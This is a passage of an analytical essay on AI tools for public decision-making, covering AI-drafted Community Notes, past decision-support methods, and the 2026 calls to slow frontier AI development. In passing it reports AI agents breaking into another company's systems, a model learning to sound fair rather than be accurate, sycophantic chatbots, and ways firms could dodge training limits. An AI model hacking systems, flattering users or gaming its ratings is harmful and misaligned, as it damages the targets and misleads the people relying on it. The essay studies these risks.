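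This is close to the border between tool and agent, because the software chooses posts and submits notes without anyone's approval, though no note appears under a post until people have rated it. DiResta's writer is more clearly a bounded tool, because she approves each note before it goes to the raters.

AI writers' share of notes grew quickly. They wrote only 7.4% of all proposed notes in R Street Institute's seven months of data. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, which worried that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now controlled fact-checking on X. But in June, X's own Community Writer, which runs several accounts, produced 52% of the notes rated helpful, so the corrections are now drafted mainly by X itself.

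Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes becoming visible each day rose by 86% in about a year. That is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. But 42% of posts with a helpful note in June had no note from a person, which suggests AI is covering many posts that people would have missed.

### Are the AI notes better?

Li and Bakker of MIT ran the best independent test. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and they compared these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher on average than the human notes, but in one version of the analysis right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

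Despite the better ratings, 13% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). R Street Institute found the opposite pattern across all AI writers, with 18.0% of AI notes becoming visible. The two comparisons cover different sets of AI writers, and R Street Institute didn't limit its comparison to notes on the same posts.

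Raters found the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative, but were more likely to say they weren't needed. In many of those cases, the AI had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

These results concern ratings, not accuracy. People who criticised a note were about as likely to mark it as incorrect whether a person or the AI had written it. X also trained one version of Grok on what raters had found helpful, so it may have learned to sound fair instead of being right, which is similar to Wei Dai's worry about AI philosophers. A note with a source is easier to check than a philosophical argument, but a volunteer rater may not follow the link.

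The hit rate also gives writers a bad incentive to avoid disputed subjects. A writer that specialises in disputed elections will have a lower hit rate than one that covers uncontroversial subjects, so X will let it write less. DiResta's bot began writing about health partly to raise its output. Its notes on harmless topics, such as what causes body odour, did well, but its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe got a very hostile reception. The Community Writer could make this worse because it deletes failing notes. It can delete a note after three ratings if it is confident enough, so a few hostile early raters might get an accurate note deleted before others see it.

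X's control over the drafting is also concerning. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Musk has deliberately tried to make Grok "less woke", and that Grok has made false claims about past events. Raters can reject a slanted note, but the system still needs people to write the corrections that Grok never drafts. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, which should help outsiders check whether its choice of posts is slanted.

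X has also tried giving people a larger role in drafting notes. With Collaborative Notes, launched in early 2026, an experienced contributor requests a note, an AI drafts it, and others rate the draft and suggest changes. The AI can then revise it. The note's status becomes final after two weeks without changes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Agreement is not truth

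No term in the formula represents whether a note is true. Suppose the ban really has eliminated a million jobs, and someone adds a note saying so to a post that denies it. If the ban's supporters refuse to believe the figure, the note will fail, as the one about AI companies did. A false note could pass if both sides believed it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that community notes depend on people rating in good faith and on their agreement being a reliable guide to accuracy. It advises Meta not to introduce them in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks.

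The system is also of little help with questions of value. If someone posts that the ban is unfair to young people, a note could correct a false unemployment figure behind the claim but couldn't settle whether the ban is unfair. Raters also penalise notes that contain opinion.

Wojcik and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They chose to show fewer bad notes, even if that meant missing some good ones, because bad notes would damage the community and its reputation. They also acknowledged that the algorithm needs some agreement between the parties, and that in an extreme case it might work well only on trivial topics. They said that in practice it had produced high-quality notes on contentious political and health questions.

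I find the first part of this reply convincing. A note that only one side accepts may do little to persuade the other, and a system that published many such notes would probably lose the trust that makes it useful. DiResta grants that Community Notes has more legitimacy than professional fact-checking among people who distrust institutions. I find the reply's optimism about contentious topics less convincing, given what Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found four years later.

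The reply also doesn't help someone who sees a false post with no note and assumes that nobody could find anything wrong with it. Platforms could tell readers that most proposed notes never appear, and could link to an election office's own statement whether or not raters like it. Professional fact-checkers could estimate how many accurate notes the bridging rule blocks by checking a random sample of notes that failed despite having plenty of ratings.

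## What earlier decision-support technologies did for policy

Community Notes and most of the other tools described so far are too new for anyone to know how they will affect policy. But governments have been trying to improve their decisions with new analytic methods since at least the 1960s, and some of those attempts have run long enough to judge.

### Programme budgeting

In 1961 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his comptroller, Charles Hitch, introduced the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System. According to Brookings' *Financing the fight* (2021), officials started from a defence plan, listed different ways of carrying it out, and used systems analysis to find the cheapest one that would work. Systems analysis compares the costs and effects of whole options, usually in numbers. Officials considered everything with the same purpose as a group, whichever part of the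 armed forces it belonged to.

Suppose the purpose is to be able to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. The figures here are invented:

| Weapon | Warheads per $1 billion | Share that survive an attack | Survivors per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Land-based missiles | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Submarine missiles | 20 | 80% | 16 |

Bombers cost the least per warhead, but submarines cost the least per warhead left to retaliate with after an attack. An air force that planned its budget alone would have little reason to compare the two.

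In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the rest of the government to adopt the system. In his *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, he promised "sounder judgment through more accurate information". Held (1966) reported in *PPBS comes to Washington* that agencies had to define their main objectives, analyse other ways of reaching them, and plan their spending more than a year ahead. They submitted their first plans under the system in May 1966, so they had about nine months to learn a method the Defense Department had used for years.

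The government-wide experiment failed, though the Defense Department kept the system. Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, warned against seeking technical fixes for social problems that may have no clear and certain answer. Twenty years later, *Performance Budgeting*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gave two specific reasons why this and similar schemes had struggled. Agencies found it hard to measure what their programmes achieved, so they often counted their own activity instead. A job-training agency, for example, can easily count the people it trains but not the people who found work because of the training. The schemes also offered no way to settle disagreements between Congress and the agencies about what they wanted from a programme.

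An agency that doesn't know what its programmes achieve also can't tell whether the new budgeting method led it to choose better ones. Even at the Defense Department, officials could use the method to find the cheapest way to carry out a plan without learning whether the plan was wise.

### World3

The 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model called World3 to project what would happen if the world economy kept growing. The book concluded that food production, industrial output and eventually population would decline during the twenty-first century. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) traces the model to the work of Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who founded system dynamics. In a system dynamics model, quantities affect one another over time. For instance, more industry can support more people, but it also uses up resources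 and causes pollution, which can later reduce food production.

A simpler calculation shows why growth can reach a limit sooner than people expect. Suppose the world has enough of some mineral for 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, the mineral lasts only about 47 years. Doubling the initial supply would add only 19 years.

The World3 team varied its assumptions to produce a set of scenarios, which later researchers compared with events. According to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Turner found that the "standard run", which ends in collapse, best fitted 30 years of data, and then 40. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. Growth stops within about a decade in the two that fitted best, but only one ends in collapse, caused by pollution.

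The 1972 model stayed close to the data for an impressively long time. However, Herrington also found that the differences in fit between scenarios were rarely large, which is understandable if the scenarios diverge mainly in the future. A government would most want to know whether to expect a collapse or a milder decline, and the data could not yet show which was more likely. The likely cause matters too, because running out of oil would call for different policies than pollution would.

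World3 helped to start a public debate that is still going on. Nearly fifty years later, Herrington questioned whether continuous growth should be humanity's goal. But it is hard to identify a major decision that would have gone differently without the model. One reason may be that no institution had to decide whether the world economy should stop growing. Even a finance minister who accepted everything in the book would have been deciding only the next year's budget.

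### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) addresses the much smaller question of how an analyst should choose between explanations. This structured analytic technique is meant to reduce confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

Suppose the minister's officials suspect that a foreign data centre is secretly training an AI system that would break an international ban. An analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence:

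| Evidence | Secret training | Ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use has doubled | Consistent | Consistent |
| The operator refused an inspection | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The site has bought more cooling equipment | Consistent | Consistent |

The first and third rows don't help, because both hypotheses explain them equally well. The analyst then picks the hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it, which here is secret training.

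This procedure usefully forces the analyst to consider more than one explanation, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose only one data centre in 50 hides a secret training run, and that 90% of those would refuse an inspection, compared with 20% of the others. The chance of secret training is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 8%.

The matrix has no place for the fact that secret training is rare.

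Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive training in ACH and use it. Every analyst then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each tribe.

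| | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each piece was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts more thorough in some ways, but about a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Its effect on confirmation bias was mixed. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tests ACH as people use it more than as it was designed.

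A fair objection to this test is that the puzzle included exact figures for the size of each tribe, which ACH ignores and real analysts seldom have. But Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that didn't help with a tidy problem would help with a messy one. A separate experiment on the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to analysts found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give some evidence more weight because of the order in which it arrived. A later review of six experiments concluded that ACH as a whole had little or no benefit and might do harm. The experiments were mostly small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

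Simple statistics did much better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, drew on the same experiment and found that correcting the analysts' probabilities and then combining them cut the error by 61%. If an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities that add up to 160%, for example, one basic correction is to divide each by 1.6 so that they add up to 100%.

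American and British government handbooks have recommended Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for years. Busy organisations may like it because an analyst can learn it in half a day and file the matrix it produces as proof of careful work.

### Software for meetings

Starting in the 1980s, companies and universities also tried software that let group members type ideas at the same time, often anonymously, and then rank or vote on them. SWARM is a later, related system. Most experiments with the earlier software were done with students in laboratories, and the results of meta-analyses are mixed.

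In a 2001 meta-analysis, Dennis, Wixom and Vandenberg found that decision quality depended mainly on whether the decision software suited the task. Groups that had help with the software, such as a facilitator, tended to work faster and to be more satisfied with the process. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Baltes and colleagues found that groups that communicated by computer made worse decisions, took longer and were less satisfied than groups that met face to face. This analysis covered computer communication in general, including plain text chat, so it doesn't show that the best decision software was harmful. But a ministry should not have expected better decisions just from holding its meetings by computer.

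### The spies' prediction market

In 2010 the US intelligence community launched a prediction market on its classified network. Analysts bet points instead of money on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date.

A 2018 study compared the market with the community's own reports. The reports mostly used words such as "likely", so the researchers chose 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked five experienced analysts what probability the report implied for each. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports' by 42. The market's probabilities could reflect news that came after the reports, but they were still more accurate when the analysts took recent events into account.

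A reanalysis of the data casts doubt on the market's apparent win. The five readers had given their own forecasts before they opened each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's. Their own views also seem to have influenced how they read the reports. The market may therefore have beaten poor translations of the reports rather than the judgment of the analysts who wrote them. The difficulty of translating the reports is still a serious criticism of them. In 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 points or more. A president who read "likely" might have understood something quite different from what the analyst meant.

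By one estimate, 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market. An interviewee guessed that it had been cited in finished intelligence reports only 10 to 20 times in total. Funding ran out in 2020 and the market closed.

To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting project. They grouped the answers under five headings:

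| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as weak career incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

These are opinions from a small group, many of whom the researchers knew through earlier forecasting projects. The researchers mainly asked how to make future forecasting schemes last, so they had to infer some of the reasons for the market's failure. Still, the interviewees had seen the organisation from inside, and the gap between the top three reasons and the other two is large.

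### Why accurate tools go unused

No agency took lasting responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, agreed to run it but then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside its research role. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." By contrast, programme budgeting had a powerful owner at the Defense Department in McNamara, which may partly explain why it lasted longer there than elsewhere.

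It also threatened people's standing, because a junior analyst's bet counted as much as a senior expert's and every forecast left a record that someone could later check. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would be very apprehensive about a tool that showed where they had been wrong. Analysts who take a career risk to improve forecasts see little of the benefit, which goes mostly to other people. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a 2024 policy memo, quotes Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, who argues that an improvement of one percentage point could be worth tens of billions of dollars because wars are so expensive.

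Many of the market's questions also had too little bearing on any decision. An official deciding whether to send ships to a region may not care whether the risk of a clash is 20% or 40% if the ships would go either way. One interviewee complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". World3 had the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody had the power to act on the answer to its main question.

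Finally, analysts could ignore the market without consequences. One analyst admitted he had thought its users were just bored. He didn't have to look at the forecast, and nobody would have known if he missed something by ignoring it.

Some of the doubts about accuracy may have been reasonable, because the 2018 comparison was weak. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA ran a related forecasting competition that identified the first superforecasters. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of the people interviewed knew of any attempt to include them in a finished report.

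Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), by contrast, has failed most of its tests but remains in the handbooks, perhaps because it does not rank analysts by accuracy, needs no new office and leaves the expert in charge of the conclusion. If so, a tool's effect on an organisation's internal politics may predict its survival better than its effect on accuracy does.

### Would conversational AI fare better?

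There is a good case that an AI forecaster would be more useful to officials than the market was. The market gave them a probability without the reasoning behind it, and one interviewee said that this made the numbers hard to interpret. An AI forecaster can explain its estimate, and a minister can ask it about the ban she has to decide on this week, instead of choosing from a list of questions that someone else wrote months ago.

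Ownership also matters less with an AI forecaster, because an official can get a cheap forecast without anyone else's help, whereas the market depended on thousands of analysts continuing to take part. Interviewees said repeatedly that the market needed a senior "champion" who would ask to see its forecasts, but a minister who likes an AI forecaster can fill that role herself. Some experts may also find it less humiliating to be outperformed by software than by a junior colleague.

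Samotin and colleagues nevertheless expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles, and their interviews give some reason to agree. The main advantage of a conversational tool is that it is easier to use, but interviewees raised difficulty of use less often than most other obstacles, though Samotin and colleagues note that they might have raised it more if they had used the market more. An expert whose analysis takes a month may also feel more threatened by software that takes ten minutes than by a betting game.

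When officials consult a chatbot on their own, a new problem arises because nobody records its forecasts, so nobody learns which officials or chatbots to trust. An official who dislikes an answer can reword the question until she gets one she likes, and a sycophantic model will make that easier. An agency could prevent this by logging every question and answer, but that would recreate the record of mistakes that mid-level officials feared. A low price doesn't change the incentives, and it may make a forecast easier to dismiss, since an agency that ignores a year-long study it paid for at least has to explain why.

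The case for conversational AI is stronger for individual officials than for institutions. It will probably spread quickly among people who want help with their own work, while formal decision-making changes much more slowly. A worse outcome would be for agencies to adopt it for the same reasons they adopted Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An official can use it to produce a tidy list of hypotheses and objections in seconds, then attach the list to a decision she has already made.

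Agencies could give analysts a reason to consider independent forecasts by requiring every major report to include one and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of the interviewees supported such a rule for crowd forecasts. Others thought that analysts would treat it as a formality, and that resistance to the rule could damage the forecasting tool's reputation. An agency could test these views by applying the rule to a random half of its reports for a year and comparing how often analysts in each half changed their conclusions before publication, and whether the changes made the reports more accurate.

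## When incentives are the obstacle: the 2026 calls to slow AI development

American intelligence agencies let their prediction market close partly because using it did little for anyone's career. Incentives may also explain many larger failures. People often bring about a result they all dislike because each of them gains by acting badly, and they would do the same even if they understood the situation perfectly. If most collective failures are like this, better forecasts and summaries will prevent few of them.

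### Why people don't bother to find out

The economist Mancur Olson explained part of the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an AI safety rule would be worth $20 to each of 10 million people and cost five companies $10 million each. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $50 million. But hardly anyone will give up a weekend to campaign for $20 that they would get anyway if others campaigned. Each company, however, has good reason to spend a million dollars on lobbyists. So the rule may fail even if everyone knows these figures.

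Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to inform themselves, which economists call rational ignorance. Suppose the better candidate is worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the better candidate is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. Even if an AI tool cut her research from ten hours to one minute, that minute would be worth more to her than a tenth of a cent.

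The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 100 million citizens, her vote is worth $1,000 to them on average, which would justify several evenings of reading. Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) suggests why even a generous voter might not read carefully. Unlike a mistake about a used car, a mistaken belief about tariffs does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so people can hold whichever political beliefs they enjoy. If many people enjoy the same false belief, their mistakes don't cancel out.

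People may also reason in ways that protect their standing in a group. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) by asking 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream table. On the handgun table, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most.

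This result was discouraging for anyone hoping to improve politics by helping people reason, but it has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce the effect of numeracy, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numeracy and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. People may still favour their own side, but there is now little reason to think that better tools for handling numbers would make this worse.

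Community Notes partly overcomes rational ignorance, because readers don't have to look for corrections. Its success with both Democrats and Republicans also suggests that group loyalty doesn't always stop people from accepting them. But a voter who learns the truth this way still faces Olson's collective action problem in acting on it.

### Two games

Whether information helps depends on what people would do with it. Suppose the minister's country and its neighbour both ban the training of large AI systems, and each must decide whether to keep its ban. In the invented figures below, her country's payoff comes first:

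| | Neighbour keeps its ban | Neighbour drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps hers** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **She drops hers** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the neighbour keeps its ban, she gets 4 by dropping hers and 3 by keeping it. If the neighbour drops its ban, she gets 1 by dropping hers and 0 by keeping it. Both countries therefore drop their bans and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. A perfect forecast of the neighbour's decision wouldn't help, because dropping the ban is one point better for her whatever the neighbour does.

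Now suppose both countries fear an accident more than they value getting ahead:

| | Neighbour keeps its ban | Neighbour drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps hers** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **She drops hers** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the neighbour keeps its ban. Keeping hers is worth 4p on average, and dropping it is worth

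3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

She should keep the ban if her estimate of p is above two-thirds. At 50%, she drops it, and so does a neighbour with the same doubts. If good evidence then raises her estimate to 80%, she decides to keep the ban, even though her aims stay the same.

A promise from the neighbour is not good evidence that it will keep its ban. Even a neighbour that plans to drop its ban gets 3 if she keeps hers and only 2 if she doesn't, so it will promise to cooperate whatever it plans to do. She needs evidence that a neighbour planning to drop its ban couldn't or wouldn't provide.

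### Which game are the AI companies playing?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June Anthropic called for a coordinated pause instead. According to Fudan University's summary of the reasoning, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with effective verification.

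On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories said that competitive pressure stopped any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

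That description may be wrong. A company that slows down alone does badly in both tables. To tell the games apart, we would have to know what a company would do if it were sure every rival had slowed down.

Public statements don't reveal this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

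1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best when its rivals slow down and it doesn't, so even a company that didn't intend to slow down would praise the idea.

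Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) is more cynical, arguing that Anthropic accepted evaluators voluntarily and wants governments to require them of its competitors, which would turn a burden into an advantage. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could easily afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

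Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their statements. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

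The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than that suggests. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Anthropic released new models earlier in November. UA.News' Chinese edition cites journalist Reed Albergotti's view that a slowdown suits the laboratories because each advance costs far more than the last. If he is right, companies will cooperate more easily, but a delay is weaker evidence of how much they care about safety.

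The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. This is close to asking which payoff table describes his preferences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone could be trusted to stop. So the companies may be in something like an assurance game over slowing down, but better assurance would probably not persuade Amodei to accept a long halt.

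### Presidents, chipmakers and voters

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) says in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies see the warnings as overblown or self-serving and put American dominance over China first. A good forecast might change Trump's view of the danger, but it wouldn't make him care less about beating China, which is a separate disagreement.

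Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. Each government doubts the other's motives, so software built by one would do little to reassure the other. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start, though reporting an accident is much easier than proving that no secret training is going on.

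Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with the calls to slow down. His company sells the chips used to develop AI models, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders. He may sincerely think the risks are small, but knowing more about other companies' intentions would not remove his financial interest in opposing a slowdown.

Some of the argument is about missing information. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio objects that he doesn't explain how he got from the July incident to this prediction. An argument map could separate the steps, such as how fast AI's hacking ability is growing and how well defences will keep up, and AI forecasters could put a probability on each. Amodei also claims that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the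 models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, while slowing down for a year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers could examine that claim without having to agree on values.

In late September, Trump and several technology chiefs signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A voluntary accord can't bind a company that gains by breaking it. But it can help a little in an assurance game, where each company prefers to cooperate if the others do, because a public signature makes it slightly more likely that a rival will cooperate.

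The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. By Olson's argument, a few rich companies should defeat a large, unorganised public. But the economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, thinks business loses power as an issue becomes politically prominent. If he is right, tools that help the public notice a problem may matter even when each person has little reason to study it.

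### Making promises checkable

The standard reply to the incentives objection is that some tools can change what people gain by acting badly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the two countries sign a treaty with a fine worth 2 points for secretly dropping the ban. If inspectors catch 30% of violations, the average fine is 0.6, and cheating on a neighbour that keeps its ban is worth

4 − 0.6 = 3.4.

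That is still more than the 3 points for keeping the ban. If better monitoring catches 60%, the average fine is 1.2 and cheating is worth only 2.8. Cheating is then also the worse choice against a neighbour that cheats, because it is worth −0.2, while keeping the ban is worth 0.

So monitoring can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where both sides cooperate, provided that someone can collect a fine from a side that breaks the ban. Without a fine, monitoring works only if each side can retaliate later, for instance by ending its own ban. That threat is weak if one side could win the race with a single secret burst of training.

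The companies' current promises are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a small example of making dishonesty riskier through securities law rather than AI.

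Embedded evaluators are meant to provide stronger evidence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But thezvi says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Those payments would give Accenture a reason to be lenient.

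To address the problem of secrecy, Forethought sketches a confidential monitoring system that would examine sensitive information for both parties and reveal only what their agreement requires. Here, it could read a company's training records and report whether the company had kept to a limit. If it did nothing else, it would be a bounded tool. The hard part would be convincing both sides that the software works as claimed and that the records are complete, since a company could run a forbidden experiment on computers it hadn't disclosed.

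Companies also need a limit that they can all measure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A monitoring tool could run the same test inside every company, but a company could keep its perplexity within the limit and still make the model more capable through later training or better scaffolds. Pachocki would add other measurements, perhaps for this reason.

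Legislation would reduce American companies' need to trust one another, because it would bind all of them at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start there before seeking an international agreement. Amodei now wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait, during which safety research may continue. Safety research is often hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and Anthropic decides which is which.

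### Cheaper bargaining

Tools could also help people find deals. Suppose keeping the ban would cost the neighbour $5 billion, and the minister's country would gain $8 billion from the added safety. Any payment between those figures from the minister's country to the neighbour would leave both better off. Forethought imagines automated negotiators that find such deals in minutes, with a neutral system that sees each side's confidential information.

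If the system proposed the midpoint, the payment would be $6.5 billion. But each side could gain by misreporting its figure. If the neighbour claimed a cost of $7 billion and the minister claimed a benefit of $6 billion, the system would find no deal, and the countries would lose a combined gain of $3 billion. Faster software doesn't remove this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade when each side's valuation is private. AI might help by estimating the figures from budgets and trade records instead of relying on each side's claims, if both sides gave it access.

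Forethought describes its designs as early sketches and reports no tests of them. Others have tested AI negotiators, mostly in games. Meta's Cicero (2022) played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players make private deals they are free to break, and scored more than twice the human average. Cicero was an agent playing to win, so its score is weak evidence of whether AI can help two sides find a fair deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for AI agents that then conducted more than 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better overall, though dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. The cases were invented, so the agreements had no real consequences.

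A useful experiment would have pairs of people play both games above for real money, with or without an AI monitor that reports whether the other player is keeping their promise. Researchers could vary how often the monitor makes mistakes and whether players can pay to hide information from it. The monitor should increase cooperation in the assurance game even without fines. If it also did so in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without fines, it would be changing something other than the payoffs, perhaps how ashamed people feel when caught cheating.

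Easier bargaining could also help companies fix prices or keep out competitors. An agreement among rivals to slow down might count as illegal collusion, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Even if the companies all wanted to slow down and trusted one another to do it, they might still have to wait for a government to allow it.

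## The AI-for-epistemics programme: how it expects to help, and who funds it

The confidential monitors and automated negotiators that might help AI companies keep their promises come from a programme called AI for epistemics. Its supporters want to build AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true and reason well. They want these tools soon because governments and companies may have only a few years to decide how to handle much more powerful AI.

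Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, gave an early account of how this might work, and developed it later that year in an essay for Forethought. Combined with the design sketches that Forethought published in February 2026, the plan is roughly this:

1. Developers build tools that improve AI's ability to find and explain the truth faster than its other abilities improve.
2. They show the tools to the people whose decisions will matter most, especially in governments and leading AI companies.
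3. The tools earn trust through public track records and checks by outsiders with different politics.
4. Honesty starts to pay, because people who mislead the public are more likely to be caught.
5. Leaders and voters make better decisions while advanced AI is arriving.

Making honesty pay is the most ambitious part, since it would help even people who never used a tool.

### Unforced errors and bad habits

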